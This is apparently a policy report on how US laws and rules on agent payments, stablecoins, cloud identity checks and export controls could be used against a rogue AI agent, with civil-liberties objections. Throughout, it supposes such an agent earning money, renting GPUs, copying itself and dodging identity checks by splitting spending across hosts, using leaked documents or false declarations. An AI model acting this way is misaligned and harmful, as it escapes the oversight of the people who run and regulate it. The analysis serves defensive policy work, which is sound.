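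AI companies also have the money to influence elections, and Andreessen Horowitz backs both the crypto super PAC Fairshake and its AI counterpart, Leading the Future. But Fairshake faced almost no organised opposing spending, whereas Anthropic has helped to fund a group that supports AI safety rules. Few voters in 2024 cared how DeFi websites reported sales, but after a serious rogue AI incident, many more would notice if a legislator voted to protect the company involved.

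## Could payments to AI agents be cut off?

Agent payments have richer defenders than DeFi had in 2021. Visa, Mastercard, Google, Stripe and Coinbase have built or backed ways for agents to pay. A restriction would disrupt little business today but would threaten a market these companies expect to grow.

### Cards with delegated authority

Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce the same year. Both let a customer give an agent use of a card within limits the customer sets. The network gives the agent a substitute card number, and the customer's bank approves or declines each purchase. For example, an agent allowed to spend up to $80 on running shoes could buy a $72 pair without asking the customer again.

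Every such card is linked to a person or company with a bank account, so a rogue agent would need a stolen card or one from somebody willing to help it.

Most of the legal argument about these cards is over mistakes. If an agent spends $720 instead of $72 from a bank account, US law presumes that the customer authorised the payment, because the customer handed over the credentials, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). The credit-card rules probably lead to the same result, though the customer may still be able to dispute the purchase. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to agents. A valid card number shows that an agent can pay, but not whether it should make a particular purchase. In September 2026 EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, proposed an "intent layer" for agent payments, PYMNTS reported.

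### Paying inside a web request

Agents can also pay in stablecoins without a card or an account. The main system, x402, takes its name from an old and little-used web error code, 402, which means "Payment Required". TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* describes how it works:

1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a data file or an hour of computing.

2. The site answers with code 402 and a price.

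3. The agent repeats the request and attaches a signed authorisation to pay.

4. A service called a facilitator checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain.

The site then delivers. The signature proves that the buyer controls a wallet, but not who the buyer is.

Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed x402, which launched in May 2025, and the Linux Foundation now looks after it. Google and Visa have joined the foundation behind it, according to Stellar, a blockchain organisation. Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain company that Stripe sponsors, launched the competing Machine Payments Protocol in March 2026.

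The sums are tiny. The figures below come from Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* and, for May 2026, from the data firm Artemis, as reported in CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

| System and period | Value | Payments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 since May 2025 (Visa) | $15.0 million | 109.6 million | 14 cents |
| x402 in May 2026 (Artemis) | $1.19 million | 2.89 million | 41 cents |
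| Machine Payments Protocol, first few weeks | $25,000 | 115,000 | 22 cents |

Visa and Artemis are clearly counting different things, since a full year at the rate of Artemis's busiest month, 4.85 million payments, would give only about half of Visa's total. Both counts probably overstate what agents do. The crypto news site Forkast reports Artemis's estimate that about half of x402 transactions are artificial, for example because one wallet is both buyer and seller. Forkast puts real volume at $28,000 to $40,000 a day. TRM Labs says most x402 volume does not come from agents, since anyone can write a simple script that pays this way.

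By Artemis's count, the monthly value of agents' non-card payments fell 77% between November 2025 and May 2026. Outsiders can't make a similar count for card payments, because only the card companies and banks see them.

A government could shut down x402 this month and hardly anyone would notice. The shutdown might affect a rogue agent, though, because agents already use x402 to buy computing.

### Ransom payments as a precedent

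Governments have debated for years whether to ban payments to ransomware gangs. Such a ban is the closest existing case of a law that would stop people from paying a dangerous recipient.

| Law or plan | Who it covers | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 2021 | State agencies, local governments, public schools and universities | Do not pay or negotiate; report within 24 hours | In force |
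| Florida, 2022 | State agencies, counties and municipalities | Do not pay; report within 12 hours | In force |
| Ohio, 2025 | Local governments | Do not pay unless the governing body votes to; report within 7 days | In force |
| UK ban | Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure | Do not pay | Planned; announced July 2025 |
| UK reporting duty | Victims more widely | Report an attack within 72 hours and in full within 28 days; private firms outside the ban must notify the government before paying | Planned; announced July 2025 |
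| Australia, Cyber Security Act 2024 | Businesses with turnover above A$3 million; critical infrastructure | Report a payment within 72 hours | In force since May 30, 2025 |
| US, cyber-incident reporting law of 2022 | Firms in critical infrastructure | Report a payment within 24 hours and a serious incident within 72 hours | No final rule at the start of 2026 |

No US state in the table forbids private companies to pay. The British plan would forbid some private companies to pay, because it covers critical infrastructure, much of which is privately owned. The plan needs legislation, but the cyber-security bill the government introduced in November 2025 left out the payment ban.

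There is little evidence that bans on ransom payments deter attacks. Florida outlawed such payments in 2022, but in 2024 a gang called RansomHub attacked the state's health department and published stolen data when it wasn't paid. A single case is weak evidence, and nobody knows how many attacks the ban prevented. But a gang that attacks thousands of targets automatically may not check which of them can legally pay.

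The requirements to report ransom payments are either too new to judge or not yet in effect. The US law left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule. Nearly four years after Congress passed the law, no company was yet required to report a ransom payment under it.

### Why reporting passed more easily than bans

The argument for banning ransom payments is that they fund further attacks. A hospital that pays $1 million may get its records back, but it also gives gangs more reason to attack other hospitals. If nobody could pay, the gangs would have to make money some other way.

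Under a ban on ransom payments, a small manufacturer with no working backups may have to choose between an illegal payment and bankruptcy. The criminals are usually abroad, so the manufacturer is the only party that police can easily punish. Bryan Vorndran, then a senior FBI cyber official, warned senators in 2021 that a ban would also create a new kind of blackmail, because a gang could threaten to expose a company that had paid secretly.

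A duty to report ransom payments lets the victim decide whether to pay. Reporting takes a few hours, and lawmakers can make the duty easier to accept by limiting how agencies use what companies tell them, as Australia did. Australian ministers chose a reporting duty over a ban on ransom payments, which they had considered in late 2022 after hackers published the medical data of customers of Medibank, a health insurer that had refused to pay.

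The objection about victims is weaker for rogue agents, because somebody who buys an article from an agent is a customer and can buy from someone else. The objection applies fully only if an agent turns to extortion, which is possible, since it would need only what human gangs already have. But a ransom victim knows it is dealing with criminals, while an agent's customer may think the seller is a freelancer in another country. A ban on "knowingly" paying a rogue agent would therefore rarely apply before somebody exposed the agent.

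### Who has to know the holder of a stablecoin?

The rules most likely to affect an agent's money are already under way for reasons other than AI. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, sets federal rules for companies that issue stablecoins for payments. It takes effect on January 18, 2027. The OCC has finished its rules covering areas such as reserves and redemption but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

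Two proposals fill that gap. FinCEN and OFAC's April proposal, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), covers monitoring and sanctions. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), which four other financial regulators joined in June, covers identity checks. Both distinguish an issuer's direct dealings with a customer (the primary market) from what happens to the coins afterwards (the secondary market).

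Suppose Circle issues $10 million of USDC to an exchange. The exchange sells $300 of it to a client, who pays an agent for some code, and the agent pays a GPU host. Under the June proposal, Circle would have to identify the exchange, which already has to identify the client, but nobody would have to identify the agent. FinCEN's examples of secondary-market activity include a person who pays a vendor from a self-hosted wallet, which is what the agent does here.

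*Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies considered making issuers check every holder's identity but rejected the idea as unfeasible, at least for now. The agencies have a point, because most issuers deal directly with a small number of large firms, and a passport check for every wallet that receives 14 cents would end this kind of payment.

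Under the April proposal, issuers would likewise file suspicious-activity reports only on direct dealings, and only above $5,000, up from $2,000 now. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), FinCEN decided that the burden of reporting later transfers might outweigh the benefits, even though it believes that most crime involving stablecoins occurs in those transfers. Only the duty to block and freeze coins would extend to later holders.

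Neither set of duties will start soon. Another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), expects the identity rule, which would cover about 50 issuers at first, to be finalized in 2027 and to require compliance a year later. The April rule would also take effect 12 months after the agencies finish it. They had not finished it by late October 2026, so its duties should start in late 2027 at the earliest, well after the January date BDO gave.

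If an incident happened before then, both rules would still be unfinished, but regulators might not be able to add agents to them. Agencies generally can't put something into a final rule that the public had no fair chance to comment on. A duty to identify every later holder, which the June proposal rejects, would almost certainly need a new proposal.

### The September hearing

On September 2, 2026, six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the House Financial Services Committee questioned a stablecoin issuer about AI agents that move money. Agents were one topic in a broad hearing on economic growth, whose witnesses also included the heads of the New York Stock Exchange and the Florida Bankers Association (House Financial Services Committee, *September 2, 2026, Full Committee Hearing*, 2026).

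Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, argued that agents need payment systems that never close. Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, asked him what would happen without American rules for stablecoins. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*, Tarbert answered that agents might use offshore dollar coins with weaker backing, or another currency. This is the industry's usual warning about foreign competition, but Tarbert was using it to defend the GENIUS Act, not to oppose regulation.

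Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, came closest to addressing the problem of rogue agents when he said that every agent operating in finance needs a legally traceable person behind it. He had already asked at a June hearing whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

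Circle, which benefits from agents' payments, did not really disagree. In his written testimony, *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, Tarbert (2026) said that agent commerce does not remove the need for legal identity, human accountability or supervision, "and it should not". But Circle would probably object if Congress made it responsible for finding the person behind every wallet.

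Eight days later, members of both parties introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for tracking what agents access, what they do and who built them, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Pushes AI Agents Into the Audit Trail* (2026). The bill is the closest thing to a ready draft on agent identity, but a tracking standard would not prohibit payments to untracked agents.

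At another House hearing, on December 2, members asked who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority. PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026) reported that FIS, which sells payment technology to banks, wanted liability to follow each payment system's existing rules. Congress has treated agent payments mainly as a consumer-protection matter.

### Four measures, from most to least feasible

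| Measure | Who could impose it | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of suspected payments to or from rogue agents | FinCEN, partly through guidance | Small banks, crypto exchanges, privacy groups |
| Ban on knowingly paying a rogue agent | The Treasury if there is a foreign interest; otherwise Congress | Insurers, businesses that fear extortion, GPU hosts |
| Duty to tie every agent to a legal person | FinCEN for accounts at financial firms; probably Congress for the rest | Wallet makers, DeFi firms, open-source developers, privacy groups |
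| Ban on autonomous payments | Congress | Card networks, Google, Stripe, Coinbase, Cloudflare, online retailers |

Banks could start reporting suspicious payments to AI agents within weeks. FinCEN regularly publishes warning signs of new kinds of crime and asks banks to include a particular phrase in their reports, as it did for deepfake fraud in November 2024. This requires no vote or comment period. The ransom laws suggest a broader reporting duty could follow.

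The reports might not be much use. Fraud systems treat a burst of rapid payment requests as a sign of a hijacked account, but the law firm Freshfields (2026) points out that legitimate agents produce the same pattern. Suppose a bank has a million customers with honest agents and ten whose accounts a rogue agent controls. A test that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 10,000 false reports. A small-scale agent's payments would also fall below the usual $5,000 reporting threshold.

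**A ban on knowingly paying a rogue agent** would burden almost nobody, and few politicians would want to defend such payments. Companies worried about extortion would oppose it, as would hosts afraid that prosecutors would say they should have known an agent was rogue. An exemption for victims who report promptly would address many of these concerns. Legislators might well pass the ban even though it would do little until someone exposed the agent as rogue.

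**Tying every agent to a legal person** has respectable support, including Foster's and, in principle, Circle's. A rule limited to cards and bank accounts could pass fairly easily because it would mostly codify existing practice. A rule covering every agent would also apply to x402 and self-hosted wallets, which would revive the fight that stopped FinCEN's wallet proposal. This time the industry could also argue that no one can tell from a wallet whether a person or a program controls it.

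**A ban on autonomous payments** has almost no chance of being adopted, and it would hinder a rogue agent's honest customers and suppliers most. It would also be hard to define, since a monthly subscription renews without anyone approving it. Requiring a person to approve each payment would make the smallest ones uneconomic. At $20 an hour, 30 seconds of someone's attention costs 17 cents, more than the average x402 payment in Visa's count. A temporary halt to one payment system after a disaster is more plausible, especially while so few people use it.

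### Would banks be allies?

Banks would support some of these measures, mainly those that apply to other firms. In June 2026 the Bank Policy Institute and The Clearing House, which represent large banks, told FinCEN and OFAC that the April proposal left too much of the stablecoin market without clear duties. They wanted the agencies to specify what DeFi firms, exchanges and certain custodians must do about later transfers (PYMNTS, *Banking Groups Pitch Anti-Money Laundering Rules for Stablecoins*, 2026). By August the debate had moved to the identity rule, which regulators wanted to cover secondary-market firms with their own customers (PYMNTS, *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets*, 2026).

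Banks have a commercial motive for pointing out the gap, because money kept in stablecoins is not in bank deposits, but they may still be right about it. Charles d'Haussy, who heads the foundation behind the crypto trading platform dYdX, replied that each transfer of a major stablecoin already passes through the issuer's controls, and that the real problem is offshore exchanges and unhosted wallets. However, an issuer can use those controls to stop a payment only if it knows which address to block.

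Banks would make good allies for a rule on exchanges and wallet companies, and the crypto industry had no such well-funded opponent in the 2020 wallet fight. But banks would be much less helpful if a rule made them search their own accounts for agents. In September Kathleen Kraninger of the Florida Bankers Association asked Congress for lighter oversight of small banks' own AI tools, and her members would be unlikely to welcome a duty to investigate their customers' tools as well. Banks helped to defeat the know-your-customer rule of 1998 over a similar burden.

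## Could renting compute require proof of identity?

American cloud companies have faced a proposed know-your-customer rule since 2021, but it has never taken effect. The rule covers compute rental, so it would bind the firms best placed to stop a rogue agent, although it was meant only for foreign customers.

### The order of January 2021

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It directed the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer rules for compute rental, according to a summary by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving on before investigators could work out who they were. The order relied on IEEPA, the emergency law behind the ransomware sanctions, so it had to address a foreign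 threat.

Under President Biden's AI order of October 2023, cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models, and make foreign resellers of their services check customers' identities.

Commerce proposed a rule on January 29, 2024, three years after the first order. A law firm's note, Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*, describes its duties as significant. In outline, a cloud company would have had to:

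1. work out whether a new customer was foreign;
2. if so, collect details such as a name, an address and a means of payment, and verify the customer's identity;
3. make sure that its foreign resellers did the same;
4. tell Commerce if it knew that a foreign customer's business could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks.

According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a company could not protect itself by choosing not to investigate. Commerce could also have restricted accounts for particular foreign customers or countries, much as the Treasury can isolate a foreign bank under section 311.

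The identity check had no minimum purchase and covered free trials, so it would have applied to a foreigner renting a single GPU. Its weakness was that providers would have had to decide which customers were foreign before verifying their identities. An agent that gave an address in Ohio and paid with an American card might never have had its identity checked.

### What became of the proposal

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the reporting duty for large training runs. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, which is the basis for the identity check and still seems to be in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI rules, lists the proposal as not enacted. Commerce has apparently neither finished it nor formally withdrawn it.

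FinCEN's wallet proposal was in roughly this position for most of its six years. A later official could revive the cloud proposal, but an administration that wants fewer rules could also drop it by publishing a short notice. To revive it, the Commerce Department would have to remove or rewrite the part on training, and it might need a new round of comments because the last one closed in April 2024.

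### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has concentrated instead on Chinese companies' ability to rent chips they are not allowed to buy. BIS concluded in 2009 that a company renting out computing power is not exporting anything, and it kept to that view in later opinions. In February 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and three allies wrote to senators about one result, citing a report that the Chinese company Tencent had gained access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud company without breaking any export rule.

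The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government require licences for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. RASA would extend this power to "remote access". The House text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines this as a foreign person using a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

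The House passed the bill 369–22 on January 12, 2026, after a 51–0 committee vote. It had passed an earlier version in September 2024, which stalled in the Senate, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The current Senate version is narrower:

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person's | That of people and companies from China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
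| To what | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on Commerce's control list, such as advanced AI chips |
| By what route | Any network connection | Rented servers, processors and storage |

Some House members may not have noticed the difference. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and cosponsor, told the House that the bill covered people from the four named countries, which is true only of the Senate text.

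Under the Senate version, a Chinese company that rents bare processors to train a model would need a licence, but one that uses a managed training service might not, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS. IAPS wants the Senate to cover both. It also notes that the House text seems broad enough to cover access to AI models themselves, which would give a stronger legal basis to orders like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June.

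The Senate bill touches on loss of control. According to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), the dangerous uses named in the bill include training AI models to enable "systems that evade human oversight". But that example concerns a foreign customer who trains such a system, not a system that rents a server for itself.

At the end of July the Senate had still not voted. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave the bill a meaningful chance of passing, possibly as part of the defence authorisation bill. Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so sponsors of stalled measures often try to attach them to it. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions in early October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization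 Act* (2026) urged them to agree on a final text. Unless Congress attaches RASA to that bill or passes it separately, RASA will lapse in early January and its sponsors will have to start a third time.

RASA would not by itself require anyone to prove their identity. It would let BIS require licences for remote access, but Latham & Watkins explain that BIS would first have to write regulations on which items, customers and uses need one. Those regulations could affect American renters only indirectly. The House text covers even "negligent" access, so a cloud company that never asked who its customers were might be penalised if one turned out to be a Chinese military contractor. Careful companies might therefore start asking all customers who they are. A rogue agent is not a foreign person, but it would then have to pose as an American to rent from those companies.

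### A rule without the Act

Without waiting for the Senate, the Commerce Department released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 16, 2026. It took effect three days later, with public comments to follow. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that it came amid suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

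The rule gets around the lack of authority over renting by regulating the chips instead. A company needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a lot of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the 2009 position without overturning it. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

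"A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100, a widely rented Nvidia GPU, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) interprets the rule to mean that BIS adds together the processing performance of linked data centres, but it would never add together the processing performance used by copies of an agent scattered among unrelated hosts.

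The remote-access rule is still the best recent evidence that Washington can restrict compute rental quickly. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). They already had an export-control law to use and a scandal that directly implicated rented chips. The Hugging Face breach four months earlier had led to no comparable action on compute, because it implicated OpenAI.

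### What researchers have proposed

Researchers have mostly wanted identity checks for another purpose, to let governments see who is training frontier models. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the best-known proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Cloud companies would identify customers who bought more than a certain amount of computing, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would change over time so that it covered only frontier developers. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, since a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment but nobody can easily take back a chip.

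*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and another group of colleagues, went further. It proposed that cloud companies help check what large customers said about their work and enforce the rules against those who broke them.

Governments have used similar thresholds. Biden's AI order provisionally set the threshold for reporting foreign customers at 10²⁶ training operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made operators of large clusters identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Unlike the federal measures, it would have applied to Americans too, but still only to very large customers.

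### Training a model and running one

A rough calculation shows how far a rogue agent would fall below these thresholds.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would therefore take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds, or about 69 million GPU-hours.

With 30,000 GPUs, this takes a little over three months and, at $2 per GPU-hour, costs about $140 million. A cloud company would notice a customer that large and would have negotiated a contract with its lawyers.

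Now take an agent that runs on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, which fits on one H100. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. If the agent gets through 100 million tokens in a week, it uses

2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

| Use | Operations | Share of a 10²⁶ threshold |
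|---|---|---|
| Training a model at the threshold | 10²⁶ | 100% |
| Eight H100s at full speed for a year | 2.5 × 10²³ | 0.25% |
| One H100 at full speed for a year | 3.2 × 10²² | 0.03% |
| The agent's week | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.000006% |

The training run needs about 17 million times as much computing as the agent uses in a week. Even a GPU running at its theoretical maximum speed would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold. More efficient models would widen the gap, since an agent could do the same work with less computing.

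A spending threshold would have to be very low to catch the agent. Suppose the law required identification from anyone who spent more than $150 a week on GPUs. The agent's $170–340 would exceed the threshold, while a student who spent about $100 training an image classifier over a weekend would stay below it. But the agent could avoid identification by spending $100 at each of three hosts, unless the hosts shared their records. The only robust version is an identity check on every new account, which the 2024 proposal included for foreigners. This would affect far more people than the research proposals were designed to, and would bring privacy groups into the debate.

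### Who wants identity checks, and who doesn't

National-security advocates are the main supporters. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says that closing China's route to American chips requires know-your-customer controls at cloud companies. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) quotes John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, who wants cloud companies to protect national security "by simply verifying the identity of their users". He was speaking in June 2026 about his Cloud Security Act, but the same report describes a much weaker bill than he did, one that makes it voluntary for cloud companies to report suspicious customers.

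Among the large cloud companies, Microsoft supported a version of the idea in May 2023, when it proposed that companies offering powerful AI should "know" their cloud, customers and content. Its trade associations have been less keen. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Commerce to revise or rescind the 2021 order. It called identity checks costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It preferred incentives for good security practice. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked, among other things, that cloud companies be allowed to rely on what customers certified about their own AI models.

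The Chamber has reasonable grounds to doubt that identity checks would work. Criminals can buy stolen identities or break into genuine accounts, and AI models already do well on simulated identity checks. But a check would still be useful if it made a third of an agent's sign-ups fail, because the agent would copy itself more slowly. That matters if hosts are closing its accounts at the same time. Letting customers certify themselves would be much less effective, because an agent can easily make a false declaration.

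Small GPU hosts have said less in public, but they have more to fear from identity checks. Many compete on price and fast sign-up, and some accept cryptocurrency from customers they never identify. Chip makers mostly worry about sales. Nvidia attacked Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. The November rule formally rescinded it, but also requires chip exporters to investigate the data centres they supply, so exporters now have a know-your-customer duty too. They might prefer cloud companies to do more of the checking.

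### Who would gain?

Large cloud companies could comply with an identity rule fairly easily. They already have billing details, contracts with their business customers and staff who deal with fraud, and they often require new customers to request access to the best GPUs. None of this proves a customer's identity, but identity checks could build on it.

Suppose an identity system costs $300,000 a year for software and two employees, plus $1 for each new customer. A cloud company with a million new customers a year would pay $1.30 per customer. A host with 1,000 would pay $301, about as much as a customer's first week of GPU time. The gap would be smaller in practice, because a small host can pay a specialist firm to do the checks. The host would still have to keep records, deal with rejected customers and answer to a regulator.

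The November rule favours American companies more directly. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore get chips for its data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

Little in the largest companies' record suggests that they will lobby for identity checks to get rid of small rivals. The Chamber, which represents many big businesses, opposed the 2021 order and cited the effect on small businesses as one of its reasons. Large companies may gain relative to small ones and still prefer no rule, since they would have to pay to comply and would lose some customers. They are more likely to resist until a rule looks inevitable and then ask for one that suits their existing systems.

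### What could pass after an incident

The easiest measure would be a variant of the Cloud Security Act. Current law limits what cloud companies may tell the government about their customers, with an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. An agent renting GPUs might not count as such an emergency. Congress could protect companies from lawsuits when they report suspected rogue agents. The industry would have little reason to object, because reporting would be voluntary. The measure would help only if a cloud company noticed something unusual.

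Identity checks for foreign customers come next. The Commerce Department has an order, a draft rule and three years of complaints about the draft, and it could probably finish the rule within several months if the White House insisted. The large cloud providers would ask for time to comply and probably get about a year.

An identity check on every customer, including Americans, is much less likely to be adopted. Neither the 2021 order nor RASA authorises it, and the federal bills on compute have all been about foreigners. Congress would have to write new legislation or borrow from SB 1047 and remove its threshold. The prospects might improve if an agent did serious damage from a GPU it had rented under an invented name, because voters, who are used to showing identification to open a bank account, would wonder why nobody had asked for it.

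## Would civil-liberties objections stop identity checks?

Privacy groups would object to an identity check on every GPU customer, and in 2026 they were fighting a similar plan for telephones. On April 30 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed that phone companies collect a name, physical address, government ID number and second phone number from every new or renewing customer. Fortune (2026) reported that the FCC modelled the plan on banks' identity checks and that critics expect it to end anonymous prepaid phones.

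The FCC wants to reduce robocalls. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, argued that some phone companies had failed to vet their customers, according to PYMNTS. Jameson Lopp's blog notes that Carr and two other commissioners, one of them a Democrat, approved the proposal. By early December the FCC had apparently not adopted it. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC did vote on November 19 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers. As with compute, restricting foreign firms was easier than checking every American.

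### The case against showing ID

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the FCC to abandon the plan. Most of their arguments would also apply to rented computers and payments.

Civil-liberties groups argue that some people will speak only if nobody can trace them. EFF's examples include people escaping domestic violence, journalists contacting confidential sources and callers to suicide hotlines. EFF says anonymous calls give people "the courage to participate in politics". Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also made a free-speech objection to the Commerce Department's cloud proposal. The objection is strong for ordinary web servers, since a dissident may run a blog on one. It is weaker for GPUs, which few people need to publish anything. However, someone might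 rent a GPU to ask an open-weight model about an illness without an AI company keeping the conversation.

Stored identity data can also leak. EFF cites a leak AT&T disclosed in 2024, which affected 7.6 million current and more than 65 million former customers, and a 2023 theft of data on nearly 36 million Comcast customers. EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to senators about age checks, contrasts a bouncer who looks at your card and gives it back with an online service that may save your details in a database. This objection is hard to dismiss because a rogue agent could use leaked documents to pass another host's identity check.

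Identity checks could exclude people who lack suitable documents. According to EFF, about 2.6 million adult US citizens have no government photo ID, and over 34.5 million have neither a driver's licence nor a state ID card with their current name or address. A check that requires a current address could therefore exclude about 13 times as many people as one that accepts any government photo ID. Few of these people rent GPUs, so their exclusion would matter much more if the check applied to payments.

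EFF also expects governments to find new uses for identity checks. The FCC's proposal already mentions "fraud, espionage, or influence operations", which have little to do with robocalls. A post listed on *Molly Buckley's Techdirt Profile* recalls that supporters of age checks once said they only wanted to keep children away from adult content, whereas several states now want to ban young people from social media. Australia has banned under-16s from holding social media accounts since late 2025, according to Techdirt's *age verification* page. The prediction was right, but each extension needed its own law, which gave opponents another chance to stop it.

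### What CDT said about the cloud rule

The Center for Democracy and Technology was less critical of Commerce's 2024 proposal. Its *NPRM on Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but asked for changes.

CDT's main complaint concerned the duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. Under the Stored Communications Act, the government needs at least a subpoena to compel a company that stores or processes data for the public to disclose a customer's name, address or payment details. CDT argued that Commerce could not avoid this requirement by writing a rule, because the general emergency powers in IEEPA do not override a specific statute. The argument seems right, and it would apply equally to a rule that made hosts send Commerce the names of customers they suspected of running rogue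 agents. Commerce could not remove this obstacle itself, however urgent the need, because only Congress can change the statute.

CDT accepted that the act allowed the identity checks, but worried about how a company would confirm that a customer was American. Foreign visitors can get a driver's licence, so companies might have to ask Americans for a passport instead.

CDT asked Commerce to make companies destroy copies of Americans' documents promptly after checking them. Commerce had proposed that companies keep information about foreigners for two years after an account closed, and CDT wanted them to keep less of it for a shorter time. These changes would make breaches less harmful without stopping the checks, but they would also leave investigators with less information.

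### Does the Constitution protect these records?

The Fourth Amendment mostly limits how the government obtains records, not whether it can require companies to create them. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping requirements. A law requiring GPU hosts to ask customers for a passport would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge too.

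Customers have had little protection once a company holds their records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his checks and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank. In 1979, it applied the same principle, now called the third-party doctrine, to the phone numbers people dial.

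In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for records of where a mobile phone has been. It said these records reveal far more than bank records do, and that people do not really choose to share them, because they can hardly live without a phone.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended that exception on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had asked Google which phones were near the bank at the time. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users and eventually three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location feature. Justice Elena Kagan answered that people don't share private information with companies "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

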